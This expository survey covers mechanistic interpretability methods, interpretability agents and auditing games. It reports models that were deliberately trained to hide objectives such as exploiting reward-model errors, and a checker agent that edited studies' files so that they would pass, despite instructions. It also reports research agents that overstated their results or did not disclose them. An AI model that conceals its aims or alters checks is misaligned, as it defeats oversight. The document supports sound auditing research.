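The boundary checks score clearly higher than the alternatives, and their lead is larger when measured against baselines, because their baselines are lower. (A score can exceed 0.85 because a swap sometimes corrects an error.) They also scored well in new conditions. An alignment that Wu and colleagues trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. Scores barely fell when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" and "False"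 instead of "yes" and "no".

The comparison of the four algorithms leaves some questions open. The two that did best are compatible, since one is a less detailed version of the other. Neither describes how Alpaca compares two prices. It might compare the dollars first, and the cents only if the dollars are equal. The other two algorithms are not fully refuted, because the search could have missed a variable that the network encodes in too complicated a way for a rotation to extract.

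### Where the candidates come from

Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they could test only the algorithms they thought of. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* says the same of earlier work and warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the actual structure. Researchers still worked this way two years after the Alpaca study. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) says they typically propose the algorithm from what they already know about the task. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which offers a way to diagnose and improve alignments between algorithms and networks, also describes the work as hypothesising an algorithm and then verifying it.

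Researchers who list candidate algorithms from prior knowledge of a task will list the ways people would solve it. For modular addition, they would have listed algorithms that use carrying but none that use Fourier transforms.

One way around this is to extract the program from the network. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent program in a language whose instructions match the operations a transformer can perform. They then intervene on the program's parts to find a small subprogram that is enough to produce the behaviour. This often recovered a simple, readable program when the transformer was small, had learned an algorithmic task and could handle inputs longer than those in training.

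Here the candidate algorithm comes from the network, so it need not resemble anything the researcher had in mind. But the method can return only programs that its programming language can express concisely. Even when a small program is sufficient, other programs may be too. Nobody yet knows whether the approach works on large language models.

### Causal scrubbing

An alignment can score well for one variable while the rest of the account is wrong or missing. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a stricter test, which requires the researcher to state a complete hypothesis consisting of a graph of the network's computation, a second graph of the proposed interpretation, and a list of which parts correspond. The hypothesis implies that any part of the network not on the list is irrelevant to the behaviour.

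Suppose a network labels triples of numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second number, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. Part C and the third number supposedly don't matter. If this is right, several replacements should be harmless:

- A's output on (5, 6, 7) can come from (8, 0, 4) instead, since the first number is above 3 in both.
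- C's output can come from any input at all.
- The second and third numbers that feed into A can come from any input.

A program works backwards from the output and makes all the permitted replacements at once, choosing the new inputs at random. It repeats this many times and compares the network's average performance under the replacements with its normal performance. The replacements are real activations from other inputs because the claim under test is that a part carries no relevant information about the current input. Setting the part to zero would test a different claim, that the network can work without that part.

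Scrubbing is good at rejecting hypotheses that leave something out. If A also depends on the third number, randomising that number will disrupt A and lower performance. Testing one component at a time could easily miss that dependence.

Causal scrubbing can't reject a hypothesis for including too much. If someone claims that A stores the exact first number, the method swaps A's output only between inputs with the same first number, which changes nothing even if A only checks whether that number is above 3. A hypothesis under which every detail matters permits almost no swaps, so it is sure to pass. Interchange interventions can catch some of these errors, because an algorithm that gives C a role also predicts when swapping C's output should change the answer.

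Scrubbing also can't distinguish between two descriptions that sort the inputs into the same groups, so, as Redwood Research acknowledges, it doesn't rule out all incorrect hypotheses. In the name task, for example, an explanation based on "the duplicated name" passes whenever one based on "the subject of the last clause" does, unless the researcher adds sentences in which the two differ.

### Patches that work through dormant pathways

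DAS looks for a direction that changes the output in the right way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a direction may have no part in the network's normal computation. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The first unit varies with the input, but no later part of the network uses its value. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero, so the network computes its output using only the third.

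We can now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve the third unit. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along $v$ is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$ and the patch works perfectly. It uses information from a disconnected unit to switch on a dormant one, which never happens when the network runs normally.

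Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the name task, the S-inhibition heads pass the position of the repeated name to the name movers, and an MLP layer in between contributes almost nothing. But DAS found a direction in that layer that removed 47% of the model's preference for the right name. When they deleted the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. At least three-quarters of the dimensions in such a layer have no effect on its output, so there are many disconnected directions for DAS to use. They even found a stronger direction of this kind after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

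A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the preference by 141%, so the model now favoured the wrong name on average. Patching only the part of the direction that the name mover heads can read reduced the preference by 128%, and patching the whole stream reduced it by 124%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS in the residual stream, which every signal at a given position has to pass through, and confirming the result by other means.

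### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by much the same team that studied Alpaca, argues that the check which exposes illusions also rejects good explanations. The team applies the check to the copying network's third unit, which carries the input to the output. After they delete the part of that unit's direction that can't affect the output, patching from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

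That result depends on not restoring the direction's length to 1 after deleting a part of it. With the length restored, as in Makelov and colleagues' procedure, the patch gives 5 and the third unit passes. But the dormant-pathway direction then passes too, because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden layer, and what remains of each direction lies along it. So the check can't tell the good direction from the bad one in this tiny network, though for a different reason than the one in the reply. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions.

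Wu and colleagues make a stronger point about the size of the effect. The suspicious direction in GPT-2 had an IIA of only 4%, so by the usual standard DAS had found nothing. A large relative change in the model's preference can also be trivial. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argue that a single component that shifts the preference by half is still important, because several components often contribute to the same behavior.

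The reply's own data give some support to that view. Each attention head in layer 8 scored about 0% by itself for the position of the name, while the output of all the heads together scored about 48%. A head that supplies a fifth of a signal may never change the answer alone, in which case its contribution doesn't show up in IIA.

Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall, training a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that this trains DAS only to return the other prompt's answer. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on new names and sentence templates.

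The rest of the dispute is about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard a dormant pathway as a real fact about how the network represents things, and they are right. That fact may interest someone who wants to steer the model, but someone studying how the model normally produces its answer should discount it. Patching the whole component takes little extra work and is a useful precaution, since an effect that appears when one direction is patched but vanishes when the component containing it is patched needs an explanation.

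### What an unrestricted mapping can align

A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without some such restriction, any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof's main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that each layer can be set to values that produce any possible output.

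The rough reason is that, if every input leaves a distinct activation, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and select an activation that leads to the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm itself, using the network's activations only as codes for the inputs.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for the name task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they tested first checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, then picks the answer. A flexible non-linear map gave an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task.

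Flexible maps also obscured where in the network a computation happens. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps worked well in early layers and badly in the third, which seems to show where the network computes sameness, but non-linear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. The exception was the algorithm that stores the first object, which stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too small.

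*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has found a causal variable that a pretrained language model encodes non-linearly, although there are clear examples in small recurrent networks. This gives some support for using linear maps on language models, but less than it might seem, because researchers have mostly looked with linear tools.

Restricting the search to linear maps isn't a complete safeguard either. Geiger and colleagues found that even rotations could raise the IIA of an untrained network if its hidden layer was very wide. The restriction also doesn't single out one algorithm, since tiny XOR networks have many perfect alignments. So "this network implements this algorithm" is an incomplete claim until the researcher says which maps the search allowed.

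Sutter and colleagues doubt that there is a principled way to choose how complex a map may be, but their experiments suggest that it is useful to test an alignment on inputs with different names, ranges or wording. An alignment that still holds is much less likely to be an artifact of the map. Their flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were also new. Similarly, in the Alpaca study, DAS reached an IIA of up to 69% on an untrained model of the same size, slightly more than always giving the most common answer would achieve, but this fell to 0% when the prompts changed.

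## Letting language-model agents propose and test explanations

Gradient descent can find an alignment between an algorithm and a network, but someone still has to think of the algorithm, choose the experiments and decide what to try when one fails. Researchers have begun to hand this work to interpretability agents, which are language models with tools for running experiments on another network. An agent works in a loop. It looks at some measurements, proposes an explanation, intervenes on the network to test it, and revises the explanation if the test goes badly. (Auditing agents, which look for a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model, work in much the same way.)

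An early example is MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024 to explain parts of networks that process images. It originally ran on a version of GPT-4 that could read images, according to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), which describes a successor. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA, with these steps:

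1. The agent retrieves the real images that activate a unit most strongly.
2. It writes a few lines of code that generate new images from text, or edit existing ones, and measures how the unit responds.
3. It updates its hypotheses and runs another small experiment.
4. When it is confident, or after 25 rounds, it writes a description and a short label.

Suppose the images that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs on grass. A program that only reads examples has to guess whether the dog or the grass matters, whereas an agent can test both by generating images of a dog on a beach and an empty lawn. But the agent tests only the explanations it proposes. If the unit responds to a low camera angle, which many photographs of dogs share, these two images may not reveal it.

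### Six circuits that people had already explained

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to circuits in language models. They gave their agent the components of a circuit and asked it what each one does. They chose six circuits with published explanations, including two for the task with John and Mary, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The smallest circuit had 8 attention heads, and the largest had 64, which keep track of which object is in which box.

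The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025. For each component, it started with measurements from ten prompts. In every round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses to explain them, and chose the next experiments. It could patch activations, look at where a head attends, or use the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into scores for possible next tokens. It could also write its own prompts. On the name task, for instance, it tried a sentence about a company and its client to see whether a head needs people's names. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job.

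To score the descriptions, Haklay and colleagues had GPT-5 match each one to the closest published description. They also built a single-pass baseline, in which Claude received a fixed set of measurements and wrote its description immediately. Both systems came fairly close to the published explanations, and the agent was not consistently better than the baseline.

Choosing experiments may still be useful despite this result, because the baseline's fixed measurements already included attention patterns, logit-lens readings and patching results, which are much of the evidence an agent would ask for. The scoring also gives vague answers a good chance of matching, since GPT-5 always has to pick one of the published descriptions and the Greater-Than circuit has only two. An agent that reaches the matching description by excluding rival explanations gets the same credit as one that guesses it.

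### Memorised papers and informed guesses

Claude may also have memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the circuit for the name task without letting it run anything, it listed the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the rest by layer and head number. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorised the circuit too. This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, most of the descriptions didn't use the published terms, and its reproduction was imperfect.

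Even when Claude showed no sign of having memorised a circuit, it could often guess how it worked. For example, it guessed roughly the right algorithm for tracking objects in boxes. Researchers have published explanations of only a few circuits, mostly for simple and well-known tasks, so a model with broad knowledge can do well by guessing, without running an experiment.

To find out whether Claude was using its measurements at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted them. They shuffled each result, for example by reassigning the logit lens's probabilities to random tokens, and showed Claude the mixture

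$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}.$$

On the name task, accuracy for both the agent and the baseline barely changed up to $\alpha = 0.7$ and fell substantially beyond that. So Claude was not simply reciting the paper. But the experiment doesn't show that Claude could have interpreted the measurements equally well without having read it. At $\alpha = 0.7$ the measurements still contain 30% of the real signal, which might be enough to work out what a head does, or just enough to make Claude recall the paper's answer.

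The published explanations used to grade agents are themselves imperfect. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still describe a real tendency, and a head can behave more regularly on the sentences of one task than on general text. Even so, an agent that correctly reported the irregularity would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label.

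### Scoring groups of heads by swapping their weights

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, a researcher should be able to give one head the other's weights without changing the model's predictions much. One set of weights (KQ) determines where a head attends, and another (OV) determines what it copies from there. The team swaps each set separately and defines the distance between two heads as

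$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far a swap moves the model's probabilities for the next token. A grouping is good if heads are close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score expresses this for each head as

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

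where $a$ is its average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1. These are the averages for the five circuits the team tested:

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Name task, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
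| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every circuit, which suggests that the measure detects real similarity. The agent's groups vary a lot from run to run. On four of the five circuits, runs that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published groups, but on the name task in Pythia-160M, score and agreement were practically unrelated. A researcher with several runs and no published groups to compare them with could use the score to choose a run.

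But the score doesn't depend on the agent's description, so a correct grouping with a completely wrong description would score just as well. Two heads that barely affect the output will also look alike, whatever they do, because swapping them changes almost nothing.

### Small circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid the problem of memorised papers is to build circuits whose workings are known but for which nobody has published an explanation. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, which introduced AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 components. The circuits came from an earlier benchmark, whose developers had compiled short programs into networks with Tracr, then retrained the networks so that their weights looked more natural while each component kept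 its function. Khan and colleagues left out the name task because models might have memorised it.

The HYVE agent handles one component at a time. It plans and codes observations of the component, proposes a hypothesis, and then plans and codes an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another, up to three in total.

One of the networks takes a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit has an MLP layer that marks each "x" and an attention head that averages the marks. In a good run, the agent found that the MLP's output differed between "x" and other letters and proposed that the MLP detects "x". It then planned to swap the MLP's activations between the two kinds of letter and check whether the network behaved as if the letters themselves had changed.

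Khan and colleagues tested four language models, three from early 2026 and one, Qwen, from 2025. Each model had to give every component one of five role tags, describe what that component does, and identify the task the whole circuit performs. All columns run from 0 to 1 except the last, for which two people rated test plans for 17 components.

| Model | Correct tag | Quality of description | Correct task | Code ran without error | Test plan, out of 2 |
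|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The tags are easier to get right than they look, because 72 of the 163 components share one tag and a program that always chose it would score 0.44. The descriptions are a better test. GPT-5.4 and Gemini both scored each description, and only the lower score counted, which limits any advantage from a model grading its own descriptions.

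The agents failed more often at validating hypotheses than at generating them. For the three proprietary models, raters found that all but one of the hypotheses they checked followed fully from what the agent had observed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code runs crashed. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests often covered only part of the claim. In one of the published examples, an agent proposed that an MLP layer detects spam by combining information from earlier words, which an MLP can't do by itself. The planned test would have shown that the layer matters for detecting spam, but not whether it combines information from earlier words.

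Newer models will probably crash less, and better helper code might solve much of that problem even for these models. The finding about hypotheses shows that these models seldom ignore their data, but not that they usually think of the right explanation. A hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong, and the best average quality of the final descriptions was only 0.59.

Testing helped Gemini and Claude more than GPT-5.4. When Khan and colleagues removed it and kept the first hypothesis, Gemini's score for identifying the task fell from 0.83 to 0.69, Claude's from 0.75 to 0.65, and GPT-5.4's from 0.63 to 0.60. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HYVE's fixed sequence of steps. Using the same Claude model, it identified the task just as often as HYVE. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in 4 it never loaded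 the network and inferred the answer from the example inputs and outputs. Because a correct answer doesn't reveal which experiments the agent ran, readers of such a report should check them.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The networks in the benchmark are tiny, with about two components to explain in each. For a more realistic case, Khan and colleagues gave HYVE a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In some components, the logit lens shows the answer clearly, although disabling them makes little difference. The team worked out a reference description of each component by intervening on it, and three people rated the agents' descriptions.

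| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini, which had given the best descriptions on the small networks, did worst here because it often treated a readable answer as evidence that the component produced it. Hu and colleagues warn against this mistake in their principle on information that is present but unused. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that a good score on small artificial networks, where almost every visible signal has a use, may not carry over to large networks with redundant parts.

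### Many explanations or the same few

HYVE tests one hypothesis at a time, and the agent that Haklay and colleagues built writes down three to five. A longer list helps only if its entries differ, and language models tend to repeat the same few. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures this tendency on puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. In one puzzle, the model is told which parts of a system change when someone disturbs a particular part, and has to propose causal diagrams that fit. In another, it is shown a stack of blocks from above and has to propose arrangements that match this view. The model makes as many proposals as there are valid answers, and its input includes its earlier proposals.

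The strongest models of 2025 almost never gave an invalid answer to these two puzzles. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 each found at least 95% of the possible block arrangements when there were 27, but 65% to 79% when there were 125. They found 58% to 72% of 160 causal diagrams. Every proposal was still valid in both larger cases. A program that picked valid answers at random, without remembering its earlier picks, would find about 63%. In a harder puzzle with logical formulas, the best model found 48%.

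The reason is easy to see with a little algebra. Suppose a model makes $N$ independent proposals, and that $K$ favourite answers receive a share $\alpha$ of its probability. Then

$$\text{expected number of different answers} \le K + N(1 - \alpha).$$

If a model puts 95% of its probability on 10 answers, 160 proposals produce at most 18 different answers on average, and 480 produce at most 34. Sampling more is therefore an inefficient way to find the rest. When Chen, Lin and colleagues tripled the number of proposals on the formula puzzle, one model found slightly more answers and two found fewer. Making the models' outputs more random didn't reliably help either.

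Most of the answers the models missed were complicated. In one comparison on the formula puzzle, none of the seven models found a valid formula with more than three operations. When asked separately for formulas of each length, Grok-4 found 17% of the long ones, and four models found more answers overall, but GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 found fewer. A researcher can try the same with an interpretability agent by asking for explanations that involve one component, then two, then several, or that use a different kind of algorithm from those already listed.

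Better models will presumably cover larger sets before they start repeating themselves. But the puzzles have at most a few hundred answers, all expressible in a simple notation given to the model in advance. Even a tiny XOR network had tens of thousands of explanations, and nobody can supply the notation for explaining a language model.

### From single components to whole projects

Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Mechanist* (August 2026), try to widen the range of ideas an agent proposes by giving it more to read. Their system can search about 13,000 studies of how AI models work and 43 million papers from other sciences. It also has code and instructions for 32 standard methods. Separate agents propose a hypothesis, run the experiments, check the results, and decide whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment. When the system could search the collection of studies, its hypotheses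 covered a broader range of topics, and that range kept growing for longer as it produced more hypotheses.

Mechanist's strongest measured result is in carrying out experiments. The team gave each system only claims from 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code, and human experts scored how reliably it tested them. Mechanist scored 83% for experimental design, 87% for data use, 92% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. These scores are roughly 9 to 13 points higher than those of Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, and over 30 points higher than those of AI Scientist, an older research system. Claude Code sometimes replaced the appropriate method with a more common one, or used a fixed intervention strength without checking other values.

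This measures how well a system tests a claim that someone else has made. The evidence is weaker for the hypotheses that Mechanist generates itself. GPT-5.6 Sol rated them higher than the other systems' hypotheses for novelty, impact and testability, but none of these scores measures whether a hypothesis is true.

One of the published case studies shows why that matters. A model is told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles (it was in New Jersey), and is then asked either what James thinks or where the final really is. In Pythia-1B, Mechanist found a head whose removal cut accuracy on what people believe from 86% to 34%. Removing certain other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. Removing random heads changed little. Mechanist's explanation is that the model has separate heads for its own beliefs and for those of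 others. But perhaps the first head copies whatever answer the prompt mentions, the other heads retrieve stored facts, and none of them has anything to do with belief. The ablation results fit both explanations. Testing a prompt that mentions Los Angeles without saying that anyone believes it would help distinguish them.

### Agents that check research

If agents can produce many such studies, someone has to check them, and agents may be able to do part of the checking. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, which is built on Claude Code. It reads a study's report and code, reruns the experiments, and uses a checklist to assess whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a fresh run produces the same numbers, and whether the finding holds for a new model or new data.

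They tried it on 30 interpretability studies, 20 produced by agents and 10 by people. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and reported 51 others that the experts had missed. When it could read the report but not the code, or read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45% on average.

In a replication of the name task, a research agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit preserved −4.2% of the model's performance, possibly because it remembered the expected result. In another study, an agent computed its main score on only the first 20 examples and did not disclose this. A third agent found a circuit whose removal did less damage than removing random components.

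The figure of 51 is probably somewhat generous. The checker ran three times, and a study failed a check if any of the runs failed it, which catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. Only one expert reviewed each study, and all three experts were authors of the paper, though they rated the checker's reports above 4.7 out of 5. More worryingly, in early runs the checker sometimes edited a study's files so that the study would pass, despite instructions not to change them. Bai and colleagues responded by restricting its access to the files and tracking every change, which seems a sensible precaution for any agent that evaluates work.

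### Choosing what to investigate

Running and checking experiments is of limited use if the agent has picked a poor question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell a promising research proposal from a weaker one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores clearly differed.

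In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs (guessing would give 50%). The team estimates that other researchers would agree with the original researchers' choices 77% of the time. Nearly all the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at other tasks.

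With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so differences between models mean little. The gap between the models and the researchers is harder to attribute to chance, though it may partly come from their using different criteria. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answer the same question, models seem to overweight how directly each one answers it. The labels record which proposals researchers prefer, and nobody has run the proposals to see which ones researchers would have learned more from.

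## Audits of models given a hidden behaviour

An auditing game tests whether a search strategy finds right answers. Researchers train a model to behave in some unusual way, give it to people who don't know what the behaviour is, and see whether they find it. This is a more direct test than researchers' opinions of a proposal, which can't settle the question.

Auditing games are probably the fairest test of a search strategy. Auditors receive a whole model and at most a vague suspicion, so they have to form a hypothesis as well as test it. The agents that explained circuits were given the relevant components in advance, and could sometimes guess or remember the answer. The organisers of an auditing game can check the auditors' answer because they trained the behaviour into the model. That answer is usually a behaviour and its cause, not an algorithm located in particular attention heads, so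 these games mostly test how well auditors explore and generate hypotheses.

### A model that tries to please its grader

The best-known auditing game comes from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores responses by imitating human judgement. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also trained the model not to reveal why it behaved this way.

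The other five errors support the official answer. The only thing the 52 behaviours have in common is that, according to the documents, reward models score them highly. The finished model also exploited errors it had never been trained to exploit, which 47 separate habits would not explain. Anthropic could therefore be fairly confident that the underlying cause was a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

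Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Their work was open-ended at first. Anthropic then told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. Access to the model and its training data varied between teams. The one team that got no training data failed, and the other three succeeded.

In the best-performing team, a single researcher found the crucial evidence in 90 minutes:

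1. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. A sparse autoencoder listed the features that were active on this text.
3. The researcher looked through the features and the training samples that activated them most strongly, until one feature turned out to respond to descriptions of reward-model errors.
4. Those samples led to the documents about the errors. Any team that found these documents could get the full list by reading them, or by asking the model what it knew about the subject.

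### What came from conversation, data and internals

Auditors got clues from talking to the model, but not the full answer. They noticed odd habits, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe, and the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started a private note and had the model continue it, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Anthropic also had the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it concealed less, and it eventually wrote a question about the central part of its own behaviour.

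The training data was decisive in finding the hidden behaviour. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and adds that there may be no small set of training documents that explains a real model's faults.

It is harder to judge how much the model's internals contributed to the 90-minute result. Anthropic then searched the training data using semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. With the same sentence as the query, this found the documents just as well. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so finding them did not require extracting a secret from the model's activations.

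Semantic search failed when Anthropic searched the data with a different query, a recipe for a chocolate omelette, and found only other recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features for reward-model errors were active among the features for cooking. Switching the error features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence that the activations contained an explanation missing from the recipe, but weaker evidence that an auditor would have found it, because Anthropic already knew which features to look for.

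The autoencoder also had an advantage, because its training data included the documents about the errors. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and used an off-the-shelf autoencoder instead. Simple questioning almost never revealed the model's aim. But one of the 20 most active features responded to the documents about the errors, and also when the model exploited an error, for example by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual label would have been little help to an auditor. The team did not run an auditing game to test whether anyone would notice the feature.

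### Agents and pooled searches

Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an agent that can start the same game from the same state any number of times. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and look at its features. It solved the game with the 52 errors in 13% of runs. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis, a tendency Chamberlin described in geologists in 1890.

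Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had a further agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. Some of the gain is simple arithmetic. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.13, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^n,$$

which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Each new run is a chance to fixate on a better idea.

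The formula gives the chance that the answer is in the reports, but the combining agent still has to recognise it among wrong answers stated confidently. Combining reports can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, if several failed runs each contain part of the answer. But it can't help if no run proposes even part of the right explanation. Language models tend to repeat the same few hypotheses, so it seems sensible to give the parallel runs different tools, starting points or instructions.

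Searching was much harder for these agents than testing. Anthropic gave a different agent descriptions of behaviours and asked it to build a test for each, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The two tasks used different models, so the comparison with 13% is rough. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the test-building agent had trouble with subtle behaviours such as self-promotion.

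Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning the game. It had used the same game to develop the agent, so the success rates may be somewhat inflated.

### Fifty-six models with 14 behaviours

A single hidden aim is a narrow basis for comparing tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. The team trained in each behaviour in two ways, using documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, at two strengths, which makes 56 models in all.

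The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and the team compared 13 configurations of tools, with 16 runs on each model for each configuration. At the end of a run the agent named up to ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. These are some of the results, averaged over all the models:

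| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling of user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Control of the target's opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
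| Responses steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. The helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time for the tool, and the agent reads all the results. Without the helper, the same tools were no better than chat alone, so most of the benefit came from searching more widely.

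User sampling, in which the model writes messages as a user, was the only kind of tool that reliably exposed the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. None of the interpretability tools helped. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With user sampling and the helper, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

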